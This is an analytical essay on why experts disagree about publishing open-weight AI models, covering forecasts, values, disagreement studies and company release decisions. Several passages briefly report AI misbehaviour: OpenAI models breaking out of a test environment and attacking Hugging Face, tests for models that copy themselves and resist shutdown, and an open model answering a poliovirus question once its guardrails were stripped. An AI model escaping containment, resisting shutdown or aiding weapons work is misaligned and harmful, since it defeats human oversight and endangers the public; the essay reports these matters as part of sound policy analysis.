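Some safety advocates would treat human extinction as far worse than a disaster that killed most people, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Evidence about models can't refute that value. It affects the verdict by changing how small the probability of extinction has to be before a person will ignore it.

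Suppose two people think the benefits of a release are worth 5,000 lives a year. One counts extinction as the loss of the 8 billion people now alive. The other also counts future generations and arrives at 8 trillion, an invented number. Their break-even probabilities for extinction are

5,000 / 8 billion ≈ 1 in 1.6 million a year

and

5,000 / 8 trillion ≈ 1 in 1.6 billion a year.

If both people believed that publishing the model added one chance in a trillion, both would favour release. But no experiment could distinguish one chance in a trillion from one in a million, and the laboratory trial described earlier couldn't reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success. The second person could in principle change their mind, but is unlikely to do so because of anything researchers can measure.

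Howard doesn't dispute that extinction would be terrible. He argues that licensing could also destroy society, because a fight over control of the most powerful models might set off the misuse that everyone fears. Someone who gave extinction enormous weight and accepted his forecast would have to oppose licensing. Giving extinction that much weight makes both dangers more important but doesn't determine which is more likely.

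### Liberty on both sides

Open-weight advocates invoke liberty more often, but safety advocates fear for it too, as Amodei's worry about authoritarian governments shows. Gladstein shares that worry, and says China is using AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. They disagree about how to protect people from such governments. Amodei wants to keep powerful chips from those governments, while Gladstein wants activists to have their own models.

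Open weights could help both dissidents and the police in a repressive country, since either can download a model. China's government gains little from published weights if, as Amodei fears, it can have a better model trained in secret. A smaller dictatorship with no AI laboratory might gain a great deal. Whether its police or its dissidents would gain more depends on the country, the model and how many copies each can run.

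A pandemic also destroys liberty, since it kills people and can lead governments to confine others to their homes, as many did during Covid-19. But if one company or government controlled the best models and answered to nobody, people might lose their freedom for much longer than a lockdown lasts.

Two people who value only liberty could therefore reach opposite verdicts. Suppose they agree that everyone would lose two years of freedom to a pandemic and 30 years to an unaccountable monopoly over AI. One accepts the probabilities that the open-weight advocate gave earlier for a pandemic and for tyranny, and the other accepts the safety advocate's.

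| Invented numbers, per year | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability of a pandemic if the developer publishes | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss of freedom from publishing | 0.0002 years | 0.02 years |
| Added probability of a monopoly if the developer doesn't publish | 0.045 | 0.0001 |
| Expected loss of freedom from not publishing | 1.35 years | 0.003 years |
| Verdict | publish | restrict |

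If the two swapped both probability estimates, they would also swap conclusions. In this example they have the same values and disagree only about which threat to freedom is more likely. Their argument might still sound like one between freedom and safety, because the first would accuse the second of giving up liberty and the second would accuse the first of ignoring danger.

The calculation assumes that liberty should be maximized. Some people instead see liberty as a limit on what anyone may do to others. On that view, a government may not stop innocent people from running a program, even if a ban would leave the world freer overall. Stallman's objection to developers' power has a similar form. A safety advocate can likewise hold that a developer may not endanger strangers, even if publishing would make the world freer overall. The table would not change either person's position.

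Even people who hold such commitments can't ignore probabilities completely. A rule against ever restricting innocent people to protect others would forbid quarantines, and a rule against ever adding to anyone's danger would forbid publishing chemistry textbooks. Anyone who allows both accepts that a large enough danger can justify a restriction and that a small enough danger can't. They still have to decide how large the danger must be and estimate it in each case.

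## What have studies of AI-risk disagreement found?

Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about AI because one of them values liberty more or refuses to endanger strangers. Researchers have tried to find out how often such differences in values cause arguments about AI. They have analyzed the arguments of podcast guests, had forecasters debate AI experts for eight weeks, and surveyed people who work on machine learning. In all of these studies, they asked about the danger of AI in general, which is only part of what open-weight advocates and safety advocates argue about, and did not ask about open weights.

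### Which claims collide in public arguments

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact points where opposing arguments contradict each other. They had language models read episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, in which Fridman interviews scientists, company founders and other public figures, typically for two or three hours. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic carried out each step separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

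The models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, and classified the premises as current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or evaluations (claims that something is good or bad). The models also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker hadn't stated. This matters for a study of values because people often don't state them. About 42.5% of the evaluations were unstated, compared with about 9% of the current facts.

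For the debate on existential risk, the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They classified 7,526 of these pairs as conflicting, meaning that nobody could hold both conclusions at once. In each conflicting pair, they looked for premises that contradicted each other. They then checked whether each contradiction would disappear if the speakers settled another one, and labeled it a root if it would not.

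One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. The models found seven contradictions between them, including three root contradictions. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so engineers can add safeguards along the way, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves. LeCun thinks good AI systems could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance, and for the same reason he doubts that countermeasures will catch up as they did with earlier technologies. Both men think extinction would be unacceptable.

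Across all the pairs on existential risk, causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7% and evaluations 11.1%. To judge whether such shares are high or low, Koçak and colleagues compared them with what the speakers talked about. If contradictions fell on premises at random, then in each pair

expected share of a type = premises of that type in both arguments ÷ all premises in both arguments.

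They averaged this over the pairs to get a baseline. The table gives the baseline and the result for existential risk and for a debate on whether AI companions are good for human relationships.

| Type of claim | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of roots | Companionship: share of premises | Companionship: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
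| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 10.4% |

Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so the thousands of pairs provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. To allow for this, Koçak and colleagues redrew the conclusions at random 2,000 times and recalculated the results. The shortfall in evaluations on existential risk was 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 7.9), so chance is unlikely to explain it.

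The low share of value conflicts may partly reflect the fact that nearly everyone thinks extinction is bad, though. When a speaker says so, or a model infers it, the number of evaluations goes up but the chance of a contradiction does not. The low share therefore shows that people agree about extinction, not that they would agree about the value of owning one's tools, which debates about extinction rarely cover.

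The result for values also depends on counting only roots. Among all the contradictions on existential risk, evaluations made up 16.1%, about what the baseline predicts from their 16.6% share of premises. Koçak and colleagues write that their conclusions hold for all contradictions as well as for roots, but the figures in their supplement don't support this for values. Evaluations make up a smaller share of roots because the models judged contradictions between evaluations to depend on another disagreement more often than other kinds of contradictions.

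Human reviewers checked only part of this work. Two doctoral students themselves extracted the arguments from 30 of the summaries and then judged the models' versions. In November 2025 one or both of them had reservations about 11 of the 109 arguments. When they repeated the check on new output in June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. But the students worked from summaries that the models had written, so they could not have noticed if a summary misrepresented a guest. They also didn't check whether the models had identified contradictions correctly or given them the right type. The only evidence on those steps is how often the models agreed with one another. When DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models found the same contradiction about existential risk, they gave it the same type 84.6% of the time. Errors on that scale probably couldn't overturn the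 finding that causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots, but they could matter for a shortfall of 5.4 points.

### A debate in which values count for more

The same method gave a different answer for the debate about AI companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better immediately. In a different episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he was concerned about AI personas on dating platforms because he values real human contact. He said nothing that disputes her measurements. The models found three contradictions between the two, all about values. Huberman could accept everything Kuyda believes about the effects of chatbots and still object to them, so exchanging estimates would not end their disagreement.

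Evaluations made up 29.6% of the roots in this debate and definitions 10.4%, both more than their shares of the premises, but neither excess is statistically significant. The debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the 95% interval for evaluations runs from about 9 points below the baseline to 17 points above it. Definitions came up because people disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship. Causal claims were still the largest type. Only 25.7% of the pairs of opposing speakers contradicted each other, compared with 82.0% on existential risk.

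A third debate, on jobs, was more like the one on existential risk. Forecasts made up 47.8% of the roots of disagreement, but some pairs still disagreed about values. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expect automation to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the losses will correct themselves, but also about what a society owes to people harmed by a change that benefits the average person.

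The five types also leave no clear place for arguments about how much evidence is enough. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that claims about existential risk can't be tested, and Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific way an AI might escape. The models labelled the root of this disagreement as factual. In a few other cases the models gave labels outside the five types, and the researchers put disagreements over whether risk estimates justify action in the evaluation category. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from those about what counts as good grounds for a belief. That gap matters for open weights, where the July letter and Amodei differ over who must prove what.

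The podcast also shows only what people say in public. Koçak and colleagues do not claim that these were the speakers' private reasons, and a guest who wants to persuade millions of listeners has an incentive to choose premises they will accept. The researchers give two responses to the worry that values stayed hidden. Their models recovered unspoken premises, and an earlier study in which opponents argued directly with each other found that they disagreed about causal models and forecasts.

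### Eight weeks of argument

That earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reports what happened when people who disagreed about AI had to answer each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the project for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. They used adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

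The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics". It found the concerned participants, who were AI experts, through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

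Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover, such as one that keeps the population below one million for a million years.

| Median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics hardly changed their estimates. The concerned group lowered theirs somewhat, but not necessarily because the sceptics had persuaded them. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, shortly before the project began.

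The researchers considered four explanations for the gap. They found moderate evidence against the idea that participants had been careless or had misunderstood one another, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the years before 2030 explained little of the gap, while different expectations for the more distant future explained more. Many of the arguments also stemmed from general outlooks on how the world changes.

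### What a single answer is worth

To test whether the groups disagreed about the near future, participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared these questions using a measure it calls the value of information.

Each participant estimates how likely an event is, and then gives a probability of catastrophe for the case in which it happens and for the case in which it doesn't. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not it rises to 29.7%. These numbers have to average out to the starting point:

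0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A question is worth more if its answer is likely to move the estimate a long way. The institute compares it with an imaginary oracle who simply reveals whether the catastrophe will occur. A standard measure of uncertainty for a probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when someone is certain. The value of the question is then the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty to expect after the answer. For the concerned participant, H is 0.562 now, 0.232 if the event happens and 0.608 if it doesn't. Weighting the last two by 20% and 80% gives 0.533. The answer would therefore remove 0.029, or about 5% of the uncertainty, whereas the oracle would remove all of it. In the institute's matching example for a sceptic, the estimate starts at 1% and moves to 3.37% or 0.41%, and the same formula gives about 9%. These results fit the institute's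 finding that at least half the participants in each group had a question at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

An alarming event can have no value on this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the probability of AI doom at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030, but her estimate of doom would be 3% whether or not the attack happened.

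Because an answer may inform two people without bringing them closer together, the institute also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between their estimates. One of the best questions for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to reduce a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

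A hypothetical example shows why the figure is hard to raise. Suppose a concerned person starts at 25% and thinks testers have a 60% chance of finding such a model, while a sceptic starts at 1% and thinks the chance is 20%.

| Estimate of catastrophe (invented numbers) | If testers find such a model | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 35% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 30.8 | 9.8 |

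An observer who thought the chance was 40% would expect the gap to shrink from 24 points to 18.2, but only because the two people disagree about what testers will find. Each person's possible later estimates must average out to their current one, 25% or 1%. If both had also put the chance at 40%, the observer would expect the gap to stay at 24 points, unless the answer could make the sceptic the more worried of the two. With that exception, a question narrows a gap on average only if the two sides predict different answers to it. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a related point about its modest result, that people would already disagree less if one question could settle most of a large disagreement.

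The two groups also tended to want different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers would make progress on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue over, were weak for both groups.

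The question about METR is still open. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, but one of the criteria is that a model can resist attempts to shut it down. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary pointed out that this could mean running copies on several commercial cloud services at once, or the much harder task of breaking into secured private computers. People who agreed on the question might therefore still disagree about the answer.

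### Centuries and worldviews

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance of at least one severe outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

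According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements all concern forecasts or causal claims.

The two groups reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics did not trust to predict the future.

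A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this last difference might be a side effect of what each group had to argue. People who expect the future to resemble the past can point to history, while people who expect a break have to explain how it would happen. Another commenter accepted this explanation but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them.

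This difference may divide people in another way over open weights, because both sides' arguments take several steps. Safety advocates argue that published weights could lead to an epidemic, and open-weight advocates argue that closed models could lead to a tyranny. A sceptic who distrusts long arguments has a reason to doubt both.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is most likely because people trust their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. People may instead be deferring to their group, which would fit Kahan's finding that people judge experts by whether the experts share the group's position. The study could not distinguish between these two explanations.

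Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent support for their view that AI disagreements are not mainly moral. None of the four explanations was a difference in values, but this is weaker support than it looks. Participants were estimating the probability of a defined event, so differences in values had little chance to appear. If the institute had asked them what governments should do about AI, it might have found different disagreements.

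### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

The institute found little sign that misunderstanding caused its participants' disagreement, but its sceptics had spent weeks on the subject. Researchers with less exposure might be sceptical because they haven't met the arguments. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which Yampolskiy has put at 99% and LeCun at close to zero.

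Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of those who replied, about two-thirds were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. He asked them how well they knew certain technical terms and had them rate their agreement with nine statements about AI on a scale from 1 to 5.

Field's respondents gave answers that fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced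 systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field found these clusters by looking at which answers went together, so they are tendencies and not two separate groups.

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. One of its central ideas is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew the term scalable oversight, meaning ways for humans to keep control of systems more capable than they are, 15% thought we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some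 scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. About 23% of respondents, or roughly 25 people, knew scalable oversight, and 15% of them is about four people. The relationship could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a safety fellowship, and this group was both the most worried and the most familiar with the terms. All nine of the group's average scores are exact sevenths when rounded to two decimals, which suggests that it had only seven members.

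Field's survey also tested whether reading about AI risk makes people more concerned. He randomly assigned respondents to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI alignment, an essay on technological danger by Bill Joy, a dramatic account of near-term AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news story about AI safety that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to establish that the reading had any effect. The test was weak, because the passages were short and only 87 respondents reached that part of the survey. But the institute's sceptics, who had a median of 80 hours to learn the arguments, raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.12%. So unfamiliarity may explain why some busy researchers dismiss the danger, but it doesn't explain why sceptics who have studied it do.

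Field also warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. With a response rate of about 10%, this could have raised the share of respondents who were worried, and the survey can't show by how much.

### From a forecast of catastrophe to a verdict on release

These studies divide people differently from the open-weight dispute. Koçak and colleagues listed the causal stories that speakers told about existential risk. Seven speakers argued one of the pessimistic stories, that a few organisations or states will use powerful AI to control whole populations. That fear is a common reason for publishing model weights, so someone who counts as a pessimist in the study may be an open-weight advocate.

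Open weights are almost absent from the podcast material and aren't one of the 107 topics into which the models sorted the conclusions. In the catalogue on existential risk, one speaker argued that open-sourcing advanced AI would release it before anyone had made it safe. Another argued that open source and competition would stop any one player from becoming dominant. Both claims are causal, which fits the study's overall result, but two speakers are too few to show what usually divides the camps. The closest large topic was the concentration of corporate and state power, which the models assigned to 138 conclusions, 101 of them pessimistic. They assigned AI-enabled biological weapons to 16 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues didn't compare opposing arguments on either topic.

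Their method also drops any claim that the other speaker didn't address. LeCun told Fridman that language models give little help with biological weapons beyond what search engines and libraries provide, and that building such a weapon takes practical expertise. This is close to 1a3orn's case against restricting open models. But Yampolskiy's argument was about controlling superintelligence and didn't conflict with LeCun's claim, so the method doesn't count the claim as a disagreement between them.

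The Forecasting Research Institute's project uses a far higher threshold for harm than people usually have in mind when they argue about open weights. An epidemic that killed a million people would fall far short of its definition of existential catastrophe, so someone could share the sceptics' 0.12% estimate and still think that open models make such an epidemic much more likely. Someone who expects the worst dangers centuries from now could also favour publishing this year's models while expecting that later ones will need tighter control. The institute's question about models that copy themselves and avoid shutdown means less once a model's weights are public, because people have already copied them.

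In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public, so people who are relaxed about AI because they believe this have a reason to be less relaxed about open weights. Field didn't ask about open weights, however.

A forecast alone can't say whether to publish. Suppose, as an invention, that publishing the weights of frontier models accounts for a tenth of each group's final estimate in the institute's project, and that any existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Over about 75 years, the expected deaths from publishing would be

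0.1 × 0.0012 × 8 billion ÷ 75 ≈ 13,000 a year

on the sceptics' estimate and about 2.1 million a year on the concerned group's. In the exchange test, one open-weight advocate valued the benefits of release at 5,000 lives a year and another at 50,000. If both weighed expected deaths against benefits and accepted the sceptics' estimate, the first would want to restrict release and the second would want to publish. On the concerned group's estimate, both would restrict.

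One of the institute's sceptics said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, since both were "too damn high". These sceptics had low forecasts but little tolerance for risk. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

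## Would better estimates bring the two sides together?

If people argue about AI mainly because they hold different beliefs about causes and the future, evidence and discussion should bring them closer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, eight weeks of both hardly moved the sceptics. But that project was about human extinction. In the dispute over open weights, experts with opposing views have signed a joint paper, two large companies have shifted their positions, and researchers have looked for ways to make open models less dangerous.

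### The Carnegie group

In late April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, invited experts with a wide range of views on open models to Bellagio, Italy, for several days of discussion. Eighteen of them, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, signed the resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024). It lists seven points of agreement and seventeen open questions.

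They agreed that open and closed models both have legitimate uses and will continue to coexist. For the vast majority of models released by then, they knew of no harms from broad access that outweighed the apparent benefits. They also agreed that some future models might be dangerous enough to justify a more restrictive release, and recommended "precautionary friction" for these, such as giving a few outsiders access first. They thought the debate had moved from whether developers should publish models in general to where to draw the line in particular cases.

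The group didn't draw that line. It endorsed marginal risk as the measure but left open which baseline to use. It found no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly should have withheld, but called this judgement tentative because nobody yet knew how to assess a model's overall effects.

In their sixth point, the experts come closest to identifying what kind of disagreement this is. They wrote that because developers decide with imperfect information, their decisions depend on their risk tolerance and appetite for uncertainty, and "these are value judgments". They asked only that developers reason well, apply their standards consistently and explain them.

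Four of the seventeen open questions are mainly factual, such as how much publishing the weights changes a model's effects and how well companies monitor misuse after release. Six are about what is right or proper, or what people should do, such as how to divide responsibility between companies and governments. The other seven are about how to improve something, such as the range of available safeguards, which takes both facts and a view of what the safeguards are for.

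Even the factual questions may not be settled. Bateman and colleagues report that people in the field disagree about what better evaluations would accomplish. Some hope that evaluations will show how close a model is to a danger zone. Others expect people to keep disputing where the danger zone begins, so officials will fall back on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle, which favours acting against a possible great harm before the science is complete. The experts also warned that people who want to delay a decision can exploit the limits of evaluations, as happened with tobacco and greenhouse gases.

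### What survived of the agreement

Microsoft and its co-signatories published their letter on open weights two years and a day after Carnegie published the paper. Both the companies and Amodei rejected a ban, so that part of the 2024 agreement had lasted, but the agreement on precautionary friction had not. The Carnegie experts thought that frontier models should in many cases go through such friction before anyone published their weights, whereas Microsoft and the others asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms. Google, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, signed the letter, and each had an employee or fellow among the Carnegie experts. Anthropic also had one but did not sign. The experts had said that their points didn't commit their employers to anything.

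American policy has also moved away from the group's fourth point, that more capable models should face more rigorous evaluation before release. August's voluntary review framework excludes open-weight models, and the government decided not to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

The experts' research agenda has fared better. Two of the Carnegie signatories, Elizabeth Seger and Peter Henderson, later joined Casper and colleagues in listing 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models. Their other co-authors included staff of Hugging Face and the Center for AI Safety. In 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held a similar meeting of more than 40 people, which led to a framework for describing how open each part of a system is, from its training data to its documentation. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* explains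 that the framework deliberately does not prescribe a correct level of openness. Specialists from different camps have found it easier to agree on terms and research problems than on how open models should be.

They have also had evidence of one real harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which the Carnegie group had named as something many different people wanted to prevent. This meets the July letter's standard of a demonstrated harm, yet neither the companies nor Amodei mentioned it in their July statements, which dealt with language models and dangers that haven't happened.

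### OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 after estimating that an attacker could gain little from them. It also had other reasons to publish. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025), a third party's summary of the announcement, OpenAI wanted governments and other users to be able to run its models on their own infrastructure, and it linked the release to American leadership in AI. OpenAI might have kept gpt-oss closed if the estimate had been much worse, but a good estimate alone would not have made it publish, since it has kept its more profitable models closed.

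OpenAI's change of position in July 2026 is harder to explain. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. By the end of that weekend OpenAI had signed the letter supporting them. Nothing in Axios' account suggests that a new estimate of the risk was the reason. OpenAI's own models had just attacked Hugging Face, but that showed the danger of closed models as much as the need for open ones.

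OpenAI may not have changed its mind. A spokesperson had told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, which is consistent with opposing "premature restrictions". OpenAI's commercial interests don't explain the signature well either, since Axios expects that a larger supply of open models could squeeze the company's profit margins just as it prepares to sell shares to the public. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid the accusations that Anthropic was facing, but that is a guess.

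### Meta from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued publicly for open-source AI. He also said on a podcast that Meta would stop publishing models if their abilities changed so much that publishing them became irresponsible. In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases. Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights.

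In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop. Zuckerberg's reasons were mostly not about risk. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he called open models a force against centralisation and said that Meta could resume publishing them because its new AI laboratory was up and running. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg also complained that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. He did address safety by promising that Meta's independent board would approve the release criteria and check whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

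On 15 October Meta published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons.

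All this fits a rule that Zuckerberg stated in 2024, and may never have changed, of publishing models below some level of danger and withholding the rest. It also fits a commercial strategy of giving away the second-best model to win developers and selling the best. The licence supports the commercial explanation, because any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before it can sell access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

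The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a company's most capable model is usually both its most dangerous and its most valuable. Observers could distinguish them if Meta kept an old model closed after it had stopped earning money, or published Muse Wonder as soon as outside testers found it safe. Until a company does something like this, its release decisions are weak evidence of whether it responds to risk estimates.

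### Why people may not believe a good estimate

Most organisations able to test a frontier model, or to publicise the results, gain or lose money depending on what the tests find. Closed developers sell access to their models, and cheap open models undercut them. The Next Web points out that Anthropic has a particular grievance, since the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. It adds that this doesn't make Anthropic's safety case wrong.

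Other companies gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips for running them, and in July it launched an alliance to promote them as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios. Hosting companies rent out models they didn't have to train. Meta launched Muse Spark Open on seven such platforms, six of which had signed the July letter.

People can have commercial motives for their views on AI safety and still hold those views sincerely. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he fears that the leading companies will form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that companies began calling for slower development when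 Chinese open models were undercutting their prices. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

Distrust changes how much a listener should learn from a report. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of danger = old odds × P(report if dangerous) / P(report if safe).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open-weight advocate and a safety advocate both give a new open model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a closed developer then reports that it is. Both think the developer would report 90% of dangerous models. The safety advocate thinks it would also raise a false alarm about 10% of safe models, so her estimate rises to 50%. The open-weight advocate thinks it would raise a false alarm about 60% of safe models, because alarms hurt a competitor. His estimate rises only to 14%, so the same report leaves them 36 points apart.

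By the same reasoning, a developer's report would persuade a distrustful person if it went against the developer's own interest. If the closed developer had instead called its rival's model safe, the open-weight advocate's estimate would have fallen from 10% to about 3%. OpenAI's low estimate for gpt-oss served the company's interest in publishing the model, so a safety advocate can discount it.

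Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks the conflict comes mostly from a breakdown of trust between people who work on AI safety and "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In his view, almost everyone agrees that society should be very careful with models able to design new weapons of mass destruction, and the current fights are mostly about how many procedural constraints to lock in now.

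The July exchange partly supports him. Neither side wanted a ban, and they disagreed about what should happen before a release. But people can agree to be careful with dangerous models and still disagree about which models are dangerous, as the experts who forecast epidemics do without any obvious dispute over procedure. More trust also wouldn't satisfy someone who, like Stallman, thinks that nobody should hold power over other people's software, even if they use it well.

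### What a test could settle

Amodei called testing before release "close to a consensus". Many open-weight advocates accept some kind of testing, and Meta ran its own tests before publishing Muse Spark Open. A shared test could answer several questions that divide the camps: whether a model outperforms those people can already download, how much its abilities improve when someone removes its safeguards, and how much that removal costs.

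Some critics think testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out whatever safety features it had when it passed. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. This is a good reason not to test refusals, but testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Yoon's demonstration doesn't show how useful the answer was, which a test would have to measure.

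Several disputes would remain, the first over who does the testing. A developer testing its own model has an interest in passing it. Government testers may know more about weapons, but Bateman and colleagues warn that they may have to keep their results secret, and that companies could capture them or politicians could interfere. OpenAI and Anthropic were giving Washington similar warnings in July, but Axios reported that in Massachusetts, Anthropic had backed a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement.

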